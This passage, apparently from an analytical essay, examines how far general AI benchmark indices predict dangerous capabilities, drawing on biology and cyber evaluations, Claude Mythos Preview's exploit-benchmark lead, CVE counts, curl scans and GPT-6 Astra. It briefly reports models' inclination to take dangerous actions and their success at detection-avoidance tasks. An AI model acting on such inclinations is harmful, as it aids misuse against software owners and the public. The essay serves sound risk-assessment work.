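How far we can trust the index to predict results on a test it doesn't include depends partly on why benchmark scores rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines this using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what is left, and so on.

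The first component explained about half the variance. The benchmarks that contributed most all had positive weights of a similar size, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model that scores high on this component does better on nearly every benchmark, so it's natural to read the component as general capability.

The second component was much weaker, and only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with random data. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office tasks, and negative weights to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five highest models on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The pattern has partly lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms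 at math* (2026) found that recent Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index predicts, but that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of that index in mathematics.

The remaining variance is hard to interpret because some of it is noise and some may be real differences in particular skills. Epoch also filled the gaps in its table with estimates from similar models, which may make the scores look more consistent than they are.

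Epoch offers two explanations for the large first component, and benchmark tables would look much the same under either. One is that there is a single underlying ability, and when developers raise it, the model gets better at everything. The other is that there are many separate abilities, each needing its own training data and work, and developers improve them all at once because customers want models that can do everything.

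The two explanations have different consequences for a dangerous ability that nobody has reported. If a single ability underlies performance across tasks, then skill at troubleshooting virology experiments will rise along with skill at coding and mathematics, even if the developer never trained the model on virology and doesn't want it to have that skill. The index would then be a decent guide to every dangerous ability, including ones that nobody has thought to test. Developers would also find it hard to make a strong general model that is weak at one dangerous task.

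If there are many separate abilities, the past correlation between general scores and virology scores reflects what developers chose to train, and it will hold as long as they keep making similar choices. But if the developer of Heron 2 removed everything about pathogens from the model's training data, the virology score could fall a lot while the general index hardly changed. Outsiders can therefore use what a developer is trying to sell as a hint about what it trained for. Finding a software vulnerability is close to ordinary programming, which every major developer trains for, so general progress should carry over to cybersecurity more reliably than to the practical side of making a weapon.

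The evidence is mixed on whether models have many separate abilities or skills that transfer widely, and Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) leaves the question open. Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its Claude models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product, which Epoch counts as slight evidence for separate abilities. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, though that spending could also produce skills that transfer widely. Epoch also reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained on, and that they do nearly as well at a large programming task in rare languages as in common ones.

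A good experiment would be to create a new test unlike anything in the training data and see whether scores on it still follow the index. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, as Epoch concedes. I would read these results as a sign that skills transfer, but less well the further a task is from what the developer trained for.

### What the tests in dangerous domains show

The most direct evidence comes from models that have been given both general benchmarks and tests of dangerous capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this kind, examined whether "safety" benchmarks measured anything beyond general capability. It gave each of 24 base models (trained only to continue text) and 22 chat models a capabilities score based on 14 ordinary benchmarks. That score captured 72% of the variance in benchmark results among the base models and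 71% among the chat models. The study then correlated the score with results on dozens of safety tests, some of which concern dangerous capabilities.

The table shows some of the results, with the signs reversed. Ren and colleagues count a more dangerous model as less safe, so their figures are negative. Here, a positive number means that more capable models did more of the dangerous thing.

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
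|---|---|---|
| Hazardous knowledge, biology (WMDP) | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hazardous knowledge, chemistry (WMDP) | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Hazardous knowledge, cybersecurity (WMDP) | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Exploiting software flaws (CyberSecEval 2) | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Complying with harmful biochemical requests (HarmBench) | 0.54 | 0.04 |

General capability predicts hazardous knowledge, as measured by WMDP, very well. This is unsurprising because WMDP and several of the benchmarks behind the capabilities score consist of multiple-choice questions. A model that passes medical exams will probably also know a good deal about pathogens.

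The relationship is much weaker for exploiting software flaws, where the model has to apply its knowledge. This may be because exploitation is more separate from the skills that public benchmarks test, or because the models of the time were so bad at it that their scores were mostly noise. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Even a correlation of 0.87 allows large prediction errors. For an ordinary linear correlation r, the typical error of a prediction is √(1 − r²) times the error from always guessing the average. With r = 0.87 that factor is 0.49, so knowing a model's general capability roughly halves the error. With r = 0.49 it is 0.87, a reduction of only 13%. Ren and colleagues used rank correlations, for which this formula is approximate. The computing power used to train their models also varied roughly a thousandfold, so their correlations have the same upward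 bias as Epoch's.

The last row of the table concerns behaviour. More capable base models complied with more harmful requests, but this relationship disappeared among chat models, which developers had trained to refuse. Later work also found no consistent link between capability and behaviour. *FUSE* (2026) uses item response theory to estimate the hazardous knowledge of models released over 41 months. Knowledge rose within every model family, but resistance to a persistent attacker improved in only some. *PropensityBench* (2025) finds that models' inclination to take dangerous actions is largely unrelated to their ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and one of the strongest inclinations, while Claude 4 Sonnet was also highly rated but much less inclined. General benchmarks can therefore help an outsider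 estimate what a model knows, but not how readily it will help with something dangerous.

SecureBio combines its biology tests into a Bio Capabilities Index, using the same method as the ECI. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* shows a clear rise in the index across generations of models. But some newer models score below older ones from the same family, because their developers have added safeguards that make the models refuse risky biology tasks. A prediction from general capability could correctly estimate such a model's ability but be far above its measured score.

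If a biology index were built the same way as the ECI, plotting one against the other would show how far models fall from the trend line. But both indices rise over time, so they would correlate even if biology and general ability had nothing else in common. A fairer test would check whether releases that gained more than usual on the ECI also gained more than usual in biology. The choice of biology tasks would matter as well. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks no longer provide useful information about current models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers think are relevant to real-world risks. An index dominated by easier tasks could miss those gains.

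Epoch AI has come closer to a direct comparison for cybersecurity. Its *Domain-specific ECI* explains how Epoch recalculates a model's capability using only the benchmarks from one field. For example, a model with a general index of 155 and a mathematics index of 160 does as well at mathematics as one would expect of a model with a general index of 160. The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 to produce a Cyber ECI. On a version of the Cyber ECI that Epoch built from about fifteen benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend.

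The general index includes almost no cybersecurity, which limits what it can show about hacking ability. Epoch scales the domain indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can reveal a sudden jump in one field, or a developer whose models are unusually good at it, but not a field that is steadily improving faster than the others. If AI systems had been improving at cybersecurity twice as fast as at everything else for years, the Cyber ECI would not show it.

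### Forecasts that can be checked

Predicting scores before anyone has them is a harder test than finding correlations in existing results, and it is closer to an outsider's position with a new release. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* for three agent benchmarks: Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges; SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs; and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research.

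They first fitted a straight line to the chatbot ratings of the best models over time, to predict the best model's rating on a given date. (The ratings came from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena.) They then fitted an S-shaped curve, like the one behind the ECI, to predict benchmark scores from ratings. The general rating plays the same role here as the index does for Heron 2.

Before forecasting, they checked the approach on 38 older models and six ordinary benchmarks. They divided the models into four groups by release date, fitted the curves on the earlier groups and predicted the scores of the later ones. The table gives the typical error (root-mean-square error) in predicting benchmark scores from each kind of information about a model.

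| Information about the model | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| General component of its other benchmark scores | 6.8 |
| Chatbot rating | 8.0 |
| Computing power used in training | 10.2 |
| Release date | 14.6 |

General scores are clearly better predictors than a model's release date alone. But an error of seven points is still large when trying to tell whether a model improved by three or four, and the tests covered reasoning, knowledge and following instructions, not dangerous capabilities. The test windows were also short, some only two months, so the check provides little evidence about predictions further ahead.

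In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench with "high elicitation", meaning the best publicly known software around the model. With a simple set-up, they expected 54% and 55%. The wide gap for SWE-bench reflects how much the set-up mattered at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the bugs with the team's own simple tools and 62% with the best public ones, a difference that a chatbot rating does not measure.

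The high forecasts were about six points too high for SWE-bench Verified and about 14 points too low for Cybench. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, then the leading score, and solved roughly 80% of Cybench. Differences in set-up could explain some of the error, and two results are too few to establish a bias. Still, the method underestimated progress on Cybench, which is the one of the two that matters for misuse. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not allow for models that reason at length before answering. They had also noted that Cybench had more room for improvement because far less effort had gone into getting good results on it than on SWE-bench. Their 95% interval for when agents would match experts on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is so wide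 that hardly any outcome could have contradicted it.

Heron 2's predicted virology score is 54.5%, just above the 52% threshold. These errors give a rough estimate of the chance that its actual score is also above the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve and are typically 7 points, as in the check on older models, the chance is about 64%. If they are typically 15 points, which is closer to the error on Cybench, it falls to 57%. Even with the larger error, the chance that Heron 2 beats the expert average of 22% is about 98%. Its benchmark table is therefore good evidence that it can outperform experts on the test, but only weak evidence that it has crossed the threshold.

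## Has a dangerous capability risen faster than general benchmarks suggested?

Heron 2's residual was invented, but outsiders can estimate a real one for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, who used it to look for security flaws in their own software. Anthropic reported a "striking leap" over its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. It also claimed a leap in two cyber skills, finding software weaknesses and working out how to exploit them. If cyber ability simply follows general ability, the general index should have risen by a similar amount.

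### A small lead on the general index

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, citing a graph by Ramez Naam, wrote in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on the ECI. In May 2026, the blog post *How good is Mythos?* estimated the gap by running Epoch's published code on the benchmark scores in Anthropic's system card. The resulting index of about 160 was one month ahead of the trend for all developers' models, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing SWE-bench Verified, which contains many faulty problems, with the newer SWE-bench Pro and adding a few other tests raised the lead to two months (0.3 to 4.5).

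Anthropic's card gives a more dramatic picture. Anthropic's own version of the index uses about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online digest of the card, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to the scores over time, one before a chosen model and one after it, and divided the second slope by the first.

| Model where the line bends | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
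|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios suggest that progress sped up, but the ratio can more than double depending on which bend is chosen. The highest ratio depends mostly on the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which took about two months. Over such a short period, an error of three points in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope by 18 points a year. The score is quite uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model. Anthropic calculates the ratio to check whether AI is speeding up its own development, but it attributed the bend to human research.

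Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the model with different trends. *How good is Mythos?* reports that the model was five to seven months ahead of the trend for Anthropic's earlier models. When Anthropic's score is converted to Epoch's scale and compared with every developer's models, the lead shrinks to 1.6 months. The second comparison is the relevant one for an outsider who wants to know whether the most capable models have improved unusually fast.

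### A larger lead on the cyber index

Epoch AI published the Cyber ECI in June 2026. Most of the benchmarks behind it require a model to develop an exploit, a way of using a known weakness to make software do something its owner does not allow. ExploitGym, for example, has 898 real weaknesses in a browser component, the Linux operating system and other programs. ExploitBench has 41, all in the same browser component, and gives partial credit for each step towards taking control. Only one of the Cyber ECI's benchmarks focuses on defence.

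Epoch had to adjust some scores before combining them. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its weaknesses can be fully exploited, so Epoch treated 65% as the maximum score. A model that succeeded on 39% of the tasks would therefore receive an adjusted score of 60%. Epoch found that the exact maximum made little difference as long as it was at least 50%.

It then compared each model with the straight-line trend since early 2025. If such a line rises by 14 points a year, a new model 8 points above it is about seven months ahead (8/14 × 12 = 6.9). Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

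An outsider relying on the general index would have expected Mythos Preview to be one or two months ahead in cybersecurity, which leaves a residual of about five or six months of progress. The residual could be much smaller, since the two ranges overlap and the estimates use different methods. *How good is Mythos?* also notes that it dated other models from their general release, but Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only partners got access. That choice could explain a month or two of the seven-month lead, but probably not all of it.

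Much of the cyber lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, simulated networks and SCONE-Bench, a set of flawed smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). Anthropic built SCONE-Bench and reported that Mythos Preview exploited every flaw in it. The other three came from outside Anthropic, so the evidence for the lead does not come only from Anthropic.

### Why Mythos Preview first looked no better than GPT-5.5

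In May, *How good is Mythos?* had found no cyber lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. Its pooled estimate put Mythos Preview 0.75 months ahead of the trend, compared with 1.36 months for GPT-5.5.

Part of the explanation is that some of the results came from an early checkpoint, a version saved during the model's development. According to Epoch, this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both on its simulated networks, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives the newer results. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and Cooling Tower is a harder exercise. The table shows how often each model completed the whole attack.

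| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | 3 of 10 | none |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Ten attempts per model is a small sample. The newer checkpoint and GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones nine times between them. If those nine successes had fallen at random among the 20 attempts, the newer checkpoint would have got six or more about 18% of the time. On the same assumption, it would have got all three Cooling Tower successes about 11% of the time. Neither result would be convincing alone, but both agree with the exploit benchmarks.

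Counting only complete attacks can also make a small improvement look like a breakthrough. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but its best attempt got through 28 of the 32 steps. The networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them, so a complete run does not mean the model could break into a well-defended company.

Saturation may also have hidden the difference. In CyberGym, a model gets a description of an old flaw in a program and has to use that flaw to crash the program. Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* considered the test unsaturated and treated this near-tie as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch suspects that the test is saturated, because the instructions do not make clear that the model must use only the described flaw. If any crash counts, frontier models succeed more than 95% of the time. Many of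 the missing points may therefore come from models misunderstanding the task, in which case two models of quite different ability could get the same score.

The blog post pooled its results by taking the median, which made a jump on a few tests even harder to see. If a model is 0, 1, 1, 8 and 10 months ahead on five benchmarks, the median is one month. The median is a sensible protection against a single outlier, but it works badly when models already score near the maximum on most of the tests and only the harder ones can still measure improvement.

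### One jump or a faster trend?

Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, disputes that there was a jump. In *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), he told a congressional subcommittee that Mythos and GPT-5.5 followed a longstanding trend. He cited the forecast by Pimpale and colleagues that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of the year, and Mythos scored 93%.

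But SWE-bench Verified is not a cyber test. On Cybench, models had already beaten the same researchers' forecast before Mythos Preview came out, and Mythos completed every task, according to Meserole's own testimony. This makes a faster cyber trend plausible, whether or not there was an extra jump in April.

AISI's measurements support the same conclusion. AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in a human expert's working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. The length grows 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second, so a model far above the first trend could be close to the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated break or part of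 a new, faster trend, partly because the models nearly exhausted its tests. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

The Cyber ECI cannot settle whether cyber ability has risen faster than general ability, because Epoch AI's scaling hides any steady difference in pace. Suppose cyber ability rises by 28 points a year and general ability by 14. Scaling halves the cyber gains, so the two trends look equally fast. A sudden jump would still be visible. Before scaling, a model 16 points above the cyber trend is about seven months ahead of it. After scaling, the model is 8 points above a trend that rises by 14 points a year, which is still about seven months.

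Task length, measured in hours of human work, is easier to compare across fields. AISI notes that its doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is close to the 4.2 months implied by software tasks from METR, a research nonprofit. So until Mythos Preview, cyber ability does not seem to have grown faster than programming ability. But programming may have improved faster than other skills, and AISI had few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models.

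### Exploiting flaws and finding them

The evidence for a jump is strongest for developing exploits, which most of the Cyber ECI's benchmarks test. In Anthropic's own trials, Mythos Preview could often use a flaw to run code of its choice on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

It is much less clear how much Mythos Preview improved at finding flaws. Epoch AI (2026) found no unsaturated public benchmark for this, so it counted CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. It included those rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Google and Linux. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. The total reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

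The timing looks less tidy when we include every organisation that reports to the catalogue. Adding the high and critical counts in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) gives these totals:

| Month in 2026 | February | March | April | May | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High and critical vulnerabilities | 1,905 | 2,926 | 2,561 | 3,247 | 5,422 | 8,491 |

October's total is about five times that of October 2025. But the count rose by half in March, before the announcement, and fell in April. People had used Mythos Preview to find bugs before 7 April, which may explain part of the March rise. The catalogue records when a flaw was published, not when it was found. Reporting habits also change. In 2024, Linux developers began adding entries for thousands of bug fixes.

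Spending rose at the same time, which is a bigger problem. Anthropic offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI started a similar programme. Companies that search ten times as hard with the same model will find more flaws. To separate the effect of spending from that of a better model, someone would have to give an old model and a new one the same code and budget. The security startup AISLE claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

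The data-transfer tool curl offers a partial check, because its maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, reports in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that someone with access to Mythos Preview ran it on curl's 178,000 lines of code. The scan produced five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false alarms and one an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in under a year, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was primarily marketing, though he acknowledged that the earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

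Epoch takes this to mean that earlier tools had already found the flaws that Mythos Preview would otherwise have found, but later events make that hard to accept. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the scan led to a release with fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, including the 25-year-old one. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, then announced 22 more for October, including one of high severity, which is rare for curl. So curl still had flaws in May, and the scan missed at least some of them. A single scan is weak evidence of what a model could find in repeated attempts, but this one doesn't support the claim that Mythos Preview could find everything.

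Mythos Preview may have had a clearer advantage in avoiding false alarms, which saves reviewers a lot of time. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) reports that Anthropic and outside security firms confirmed 1,587 (91%) of 1,752 findings rated high or critical. Software maintainers may judge differently. In November, Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reported on 45 vulnerabilities claimed by an Anthropic scanning service, which may not use the same model. The maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, partly because they had raised their standard, but another 36 were real bugs. The service was therefore right 11% of the time, or 91% if ordinary bugs count.

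The need to check and fix vulnerabilities also limits how quickly finding them makes software safer. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

### GPT-6 Astra and the contrast with biology

A second large cyber gain came a few months later. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, in which the company said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Irregular, a security-testing company that worked with OpenAI on the evaluation, compares the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

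| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, real systems with no planted flaw | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

Astra's success rate on the longer attacks had more than doubled, but an outsider who saw only the results of the simulated network attacks would have inferred a gain of six points. On the longer attacks, Mythos Preview had scored 29% and its successor, Mythos 5, 37%.

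FrontierCyber also provides better evidence about finding flaws than the catalogue does. Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed on the same set of challenges. Its successful runs also cost substantially less, with both models priced the same per unit of text, so higher spending probably does not explain the gain. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

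Scores on known vulnerabilities may overstate Astra's cyber ability. Goryachev (2026) reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for the previous model. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, reports that its score falls to 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Astra may have learnt about the old vulnerabilities in training, or the new ones may be harder. We would need the previous model's score on the rebuilt test to measure the gain there. Even if that gain is large, we would have to compare it with Astra's gain on general benchmarks to tell whether its cyber ability rose faster than they suggested.

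Biology shows no comparable sign of a jump. An online overview of the Mythos Preview card reports that Anthropic judged the model below CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, because it lacked the open-ended scientific reasoning and judgement needed for such work. The model could still have made a large gain below that threshold. But Marcus suggests a reason to expect a smaller jump in biology, which is that recent methods work best in fields such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. A computer can test an exploit in moments, which makes exploits easy to train on, while someone has to try a new laboratory protocol at the bench.

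## What does a gain of a few points on a benchmark reveal?

GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's short network attacks and 32 points higher on its long ones, so the number of points means little until we know more about the test. Most gains that outsiders see are smaller. Heron 2 beat its predecessor by two points on general science questions and by five on coding tasks. A gain of that size may be due to chance, or it may be the small part of a large improvement that the benchmark detects.

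### How much of a gain could be chance

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without a system card of its own. The model is a more expensive version of GPT-5.4 that uses more computing power on each answer. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Parv Mahajan and a co-author compared GPT-5.4 Pro's published scores with those of two rivals.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
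|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 94.4% | 94.3% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 42.7% | 44.4% | 40.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 58.7% | 51.4% | 53.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 83.3% | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| BrowseComp (finding facts on the web) | 89.3% | 85.9% | 84.0% |

Based on these scores, they expected GPT-5.4 Pro to also lead on VCT, the virology test, for which OpenAI had published no result. Before accepting that, we should check whether the model leads on the tests in the table.

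We can treat a benchmark as a random sample of the similar questions its makers could have written. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, its score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is roughly how far the score typically lies from what the model would get on an unlimited supply of such questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so the standard error of GPT-5.4 Pro's score is √(0.944 × 0.056 / 198) = 0.016, or 1.6 points. Gemini's is about the same. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is √(1.6² + 1.6²), or about 2.3 points. A common rule of thumb is to take a difference seriously when it is at least twice its standard error.

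| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.4 Pro's lead over Gemini | Standard error of the lead | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 2,500 | −1.7 | 1.4 | −1.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 2,500 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | 6.2 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

The lead on GPQA Diamond amounts to less than one question. The 6.2-point lead on ARC-AGI-2 is no stronger as evidence than the 1.7-point deficit on Humanity's Last Exam, because ARC-AGI-2 has far fewer questions. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur about 23% of the time on each test.

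Only the lead with tools is clearly too big to be chance, but it is also the result that differences in test software could affect most. The post notes that Google let Gemini run code and search the web with some sites blocked, while OpenAI did not describe its set-up in the same way. Adding more questions would not remove an error caused by such differences. So the table is decent evidence that GPT-5.4 Pro was among the best models of March 2026, but weak evidence that it would beat Gemini at virology.

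Tests of dangerous capabilities are often small too. According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, VCT has 322 questions and the latest models score between 55% and 61%. A single score in that range has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so the top and bottom of the range are only 1.5 standard errors apart. Even if Heron 2's developer published a VCT score and it matched the predicted 54.5%, it would be less than one standard error above the 52% threshold. The test would need about 2,200 questions for a three-point gain from 50% to equal two standard errors.

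These calculations treat the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same questions. With question-by-question results, one can compare the models on only the questions where they differ. Suppose GPT-5.4 Pro solved every ARC-AGI-2 task that Gemini solved and another 6.2% of the tasks. The standard error of its lead would drop from 5.1 points to 2.2, and the lead would be fairly convincing. If each model solved many tasks that the other missed, the standard error would stay close to 5 points. Outsiders who see only the totals can't tell which is the case.

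The formula can also make a result look more certain than it is, because it assumes that the questions are independent. *BixBench3* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reconstruct the analyses in published biology studies. It grades 138 outputs, but these come from only 20 studies. At a score of 50%, the standard error is 4.3 points if all 138 outputs are independent, and about 11 points if the outputs of each study succeed or fail together. The true standard error is probably between these two values.

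### Two points at the top and two in the middle

Even without noise, the same gain in points can reflect very different improvements. A model that goes from 50% to 52% makes 4% fewer mistakes, while one that goes from 96% to 98% makes 50% fewer.

Log-odds are a standard way to express a gain on a benchmark. If p is the share of answers a model gets right, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of right answers for each wrong one, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. At 96% a model gets 24 answers right for each mistake, and at 98% it gets 49, so the log-odds rise by ln 49 − ln 24 = 0.71. A gain from 50% to 52% raises them by only 0.08, about a ninth as much.

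Under the formula behind the ECI, a model's index equals the log-odds divided by the slope, plus the benchmark's difficulty. The last column of the table uses a slope of 0.1.

| Gain | Fewer mistakes | Rise in log-odds | Implied index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 4% | 0.08 | 0.8 |
| 80% to 82% | 10% | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 90% to 92% | 20% | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| 96% to 98% | 50% | 0.71 | 7.1 |

At the recent pace of 14 index points a year, the first gain is about three weeks of progress and the last is about six months. By the same conversion, Heron 2's rise from 91% to 93% in general science is 0.27 in log-odds and its rise from 61% to 66% in coding is 0.22, so the two-point gain is slightly larger than the five-point gain.

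A few answers also change the log-odds most near the top of the scale. On a test the size of GPQA Diamond, going from 96% to 98% takes four more right answers. That raises the log-odds by 0.71, but the standard error of the rise is about 0.62, so it could easily be luck.

Faulty questions make high scores even harder to interpret. If the answer key is wrong for 3% of the questions, a perfect model should score about 97%. A rise from 93% to 95% then halves the avoidable mistakes, from 4% of questions to 2%. The rise in log-odds is 0.71 when measured against this ceiling, but only 0.36 if the maximum is assumed to be 100%. A score above 97% would be suspicious, since it might mean that the model had memorised the faulty key.

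Some biology benchmarks appear to have such ceilings. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* found that scores on PubMedQA and on the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP levelled off well below 100%, which suggests errors in the questions. The ceiling can be hard to locate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* describes a set of 99 tasks, 23 of which none of the experts could solve. Anthropic does not know whether those 23 are extremely difficult or impossible. Claude Mythos Preview scored 82.6% on the other 76. If it had solved none of the 23, its total would have been 63%, and the highest possible score could be anywhere from 77% to 100%, depending on how many of the 23 can be solved.

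### Why capability has no natural unit

Log-odds are better than percentage points for comparing gains, but they are also a convention. They assume that scores rise with ability along one particular S-shaped curve, the logistic. The cumulative bell curve is another common choice and looks almost the same on a graph. The gain from 96% to 98% is nine times the gain from 50% to 52% with the logistic curve, but six times with the cumulative bell curve.

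*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is no right choice of scale for capability. To call one model a "big leap" and another a "small increment", we would need a scale on which each step was the same amount of extra capability, just as each degree on a thermometer is the same amount of extra heat. Nobody has such a scale. A benchmark score is a proxy for the skill that the test measures, which is itself a proxy for what we care about. If model A outscores model B, A is probably better, but the gap between their scores may not show how much better. An autopilot that gives the correct control inputs 99% of the time may be as useless as one that manages 90%, while a system that makes a scientific breakthrough in 1% of its attempts could be transformative.

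How progress looks over time also depends on the unit. Frontier models have improved at a fairly steady rate on the ECI, but exponentially in the length of the tasks they can complete. According to the essay, if task length were the true unit, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would exceed all the progress before it.

Benchmarks also depend on the models they measure, because their makers choose questions that will separate current models. For Humanity's Last Exam, the makers tried every question on the leading models of the time and rejected any that a model got right (University of Sydney, 2026). Those models were bound to score close to zero, so part of the later rise reflects how the questions were chosen. Epoch's method can allow for differences in difficulty, but only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the essay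 argues, the data rank the models but don't show how far apart they are.

I find the argument convincing about distances, but it applies to fewer claims than it may seem to. Whether Heron 2 is past the 52% threshold depends only on order, so answering that requires no unit of capability. The argument does apply to the claim that Heron 2 is "twice as big a step" as Heron 1 was, which compares distances. Outsiders can also use quantities with their own units, such as the hours a task takes, the cost of a successful attack, or the share of attempts that succeed.

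Anyone inferring a capability gain from benchmark results has to choose which measure to use. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* reports both an average score, which gives credit for partial answers, and a pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the model earns at least 70%, for each model on the company's biology benchmark. If a model improved from 69% to 71% on every task, its average score would rise by two points and its pass rate would rise from zero to 100%.

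### Which questions the model gained

Two models can also make the same gain on the same benchmark in different ways. Suppose a biology benchmark has 100 tasks. Seventy are easy, 20 are hard enough that only some current models solve them, and no model has solved the other 10. Two developers each release a new version of their model.

| | Easy (70) | Hard (20) | Never solved (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
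| Developer A, old model | 70 | 8 | 0 | 78 |
| Developer A, new model | 70 | 14 | 0 | 84 |
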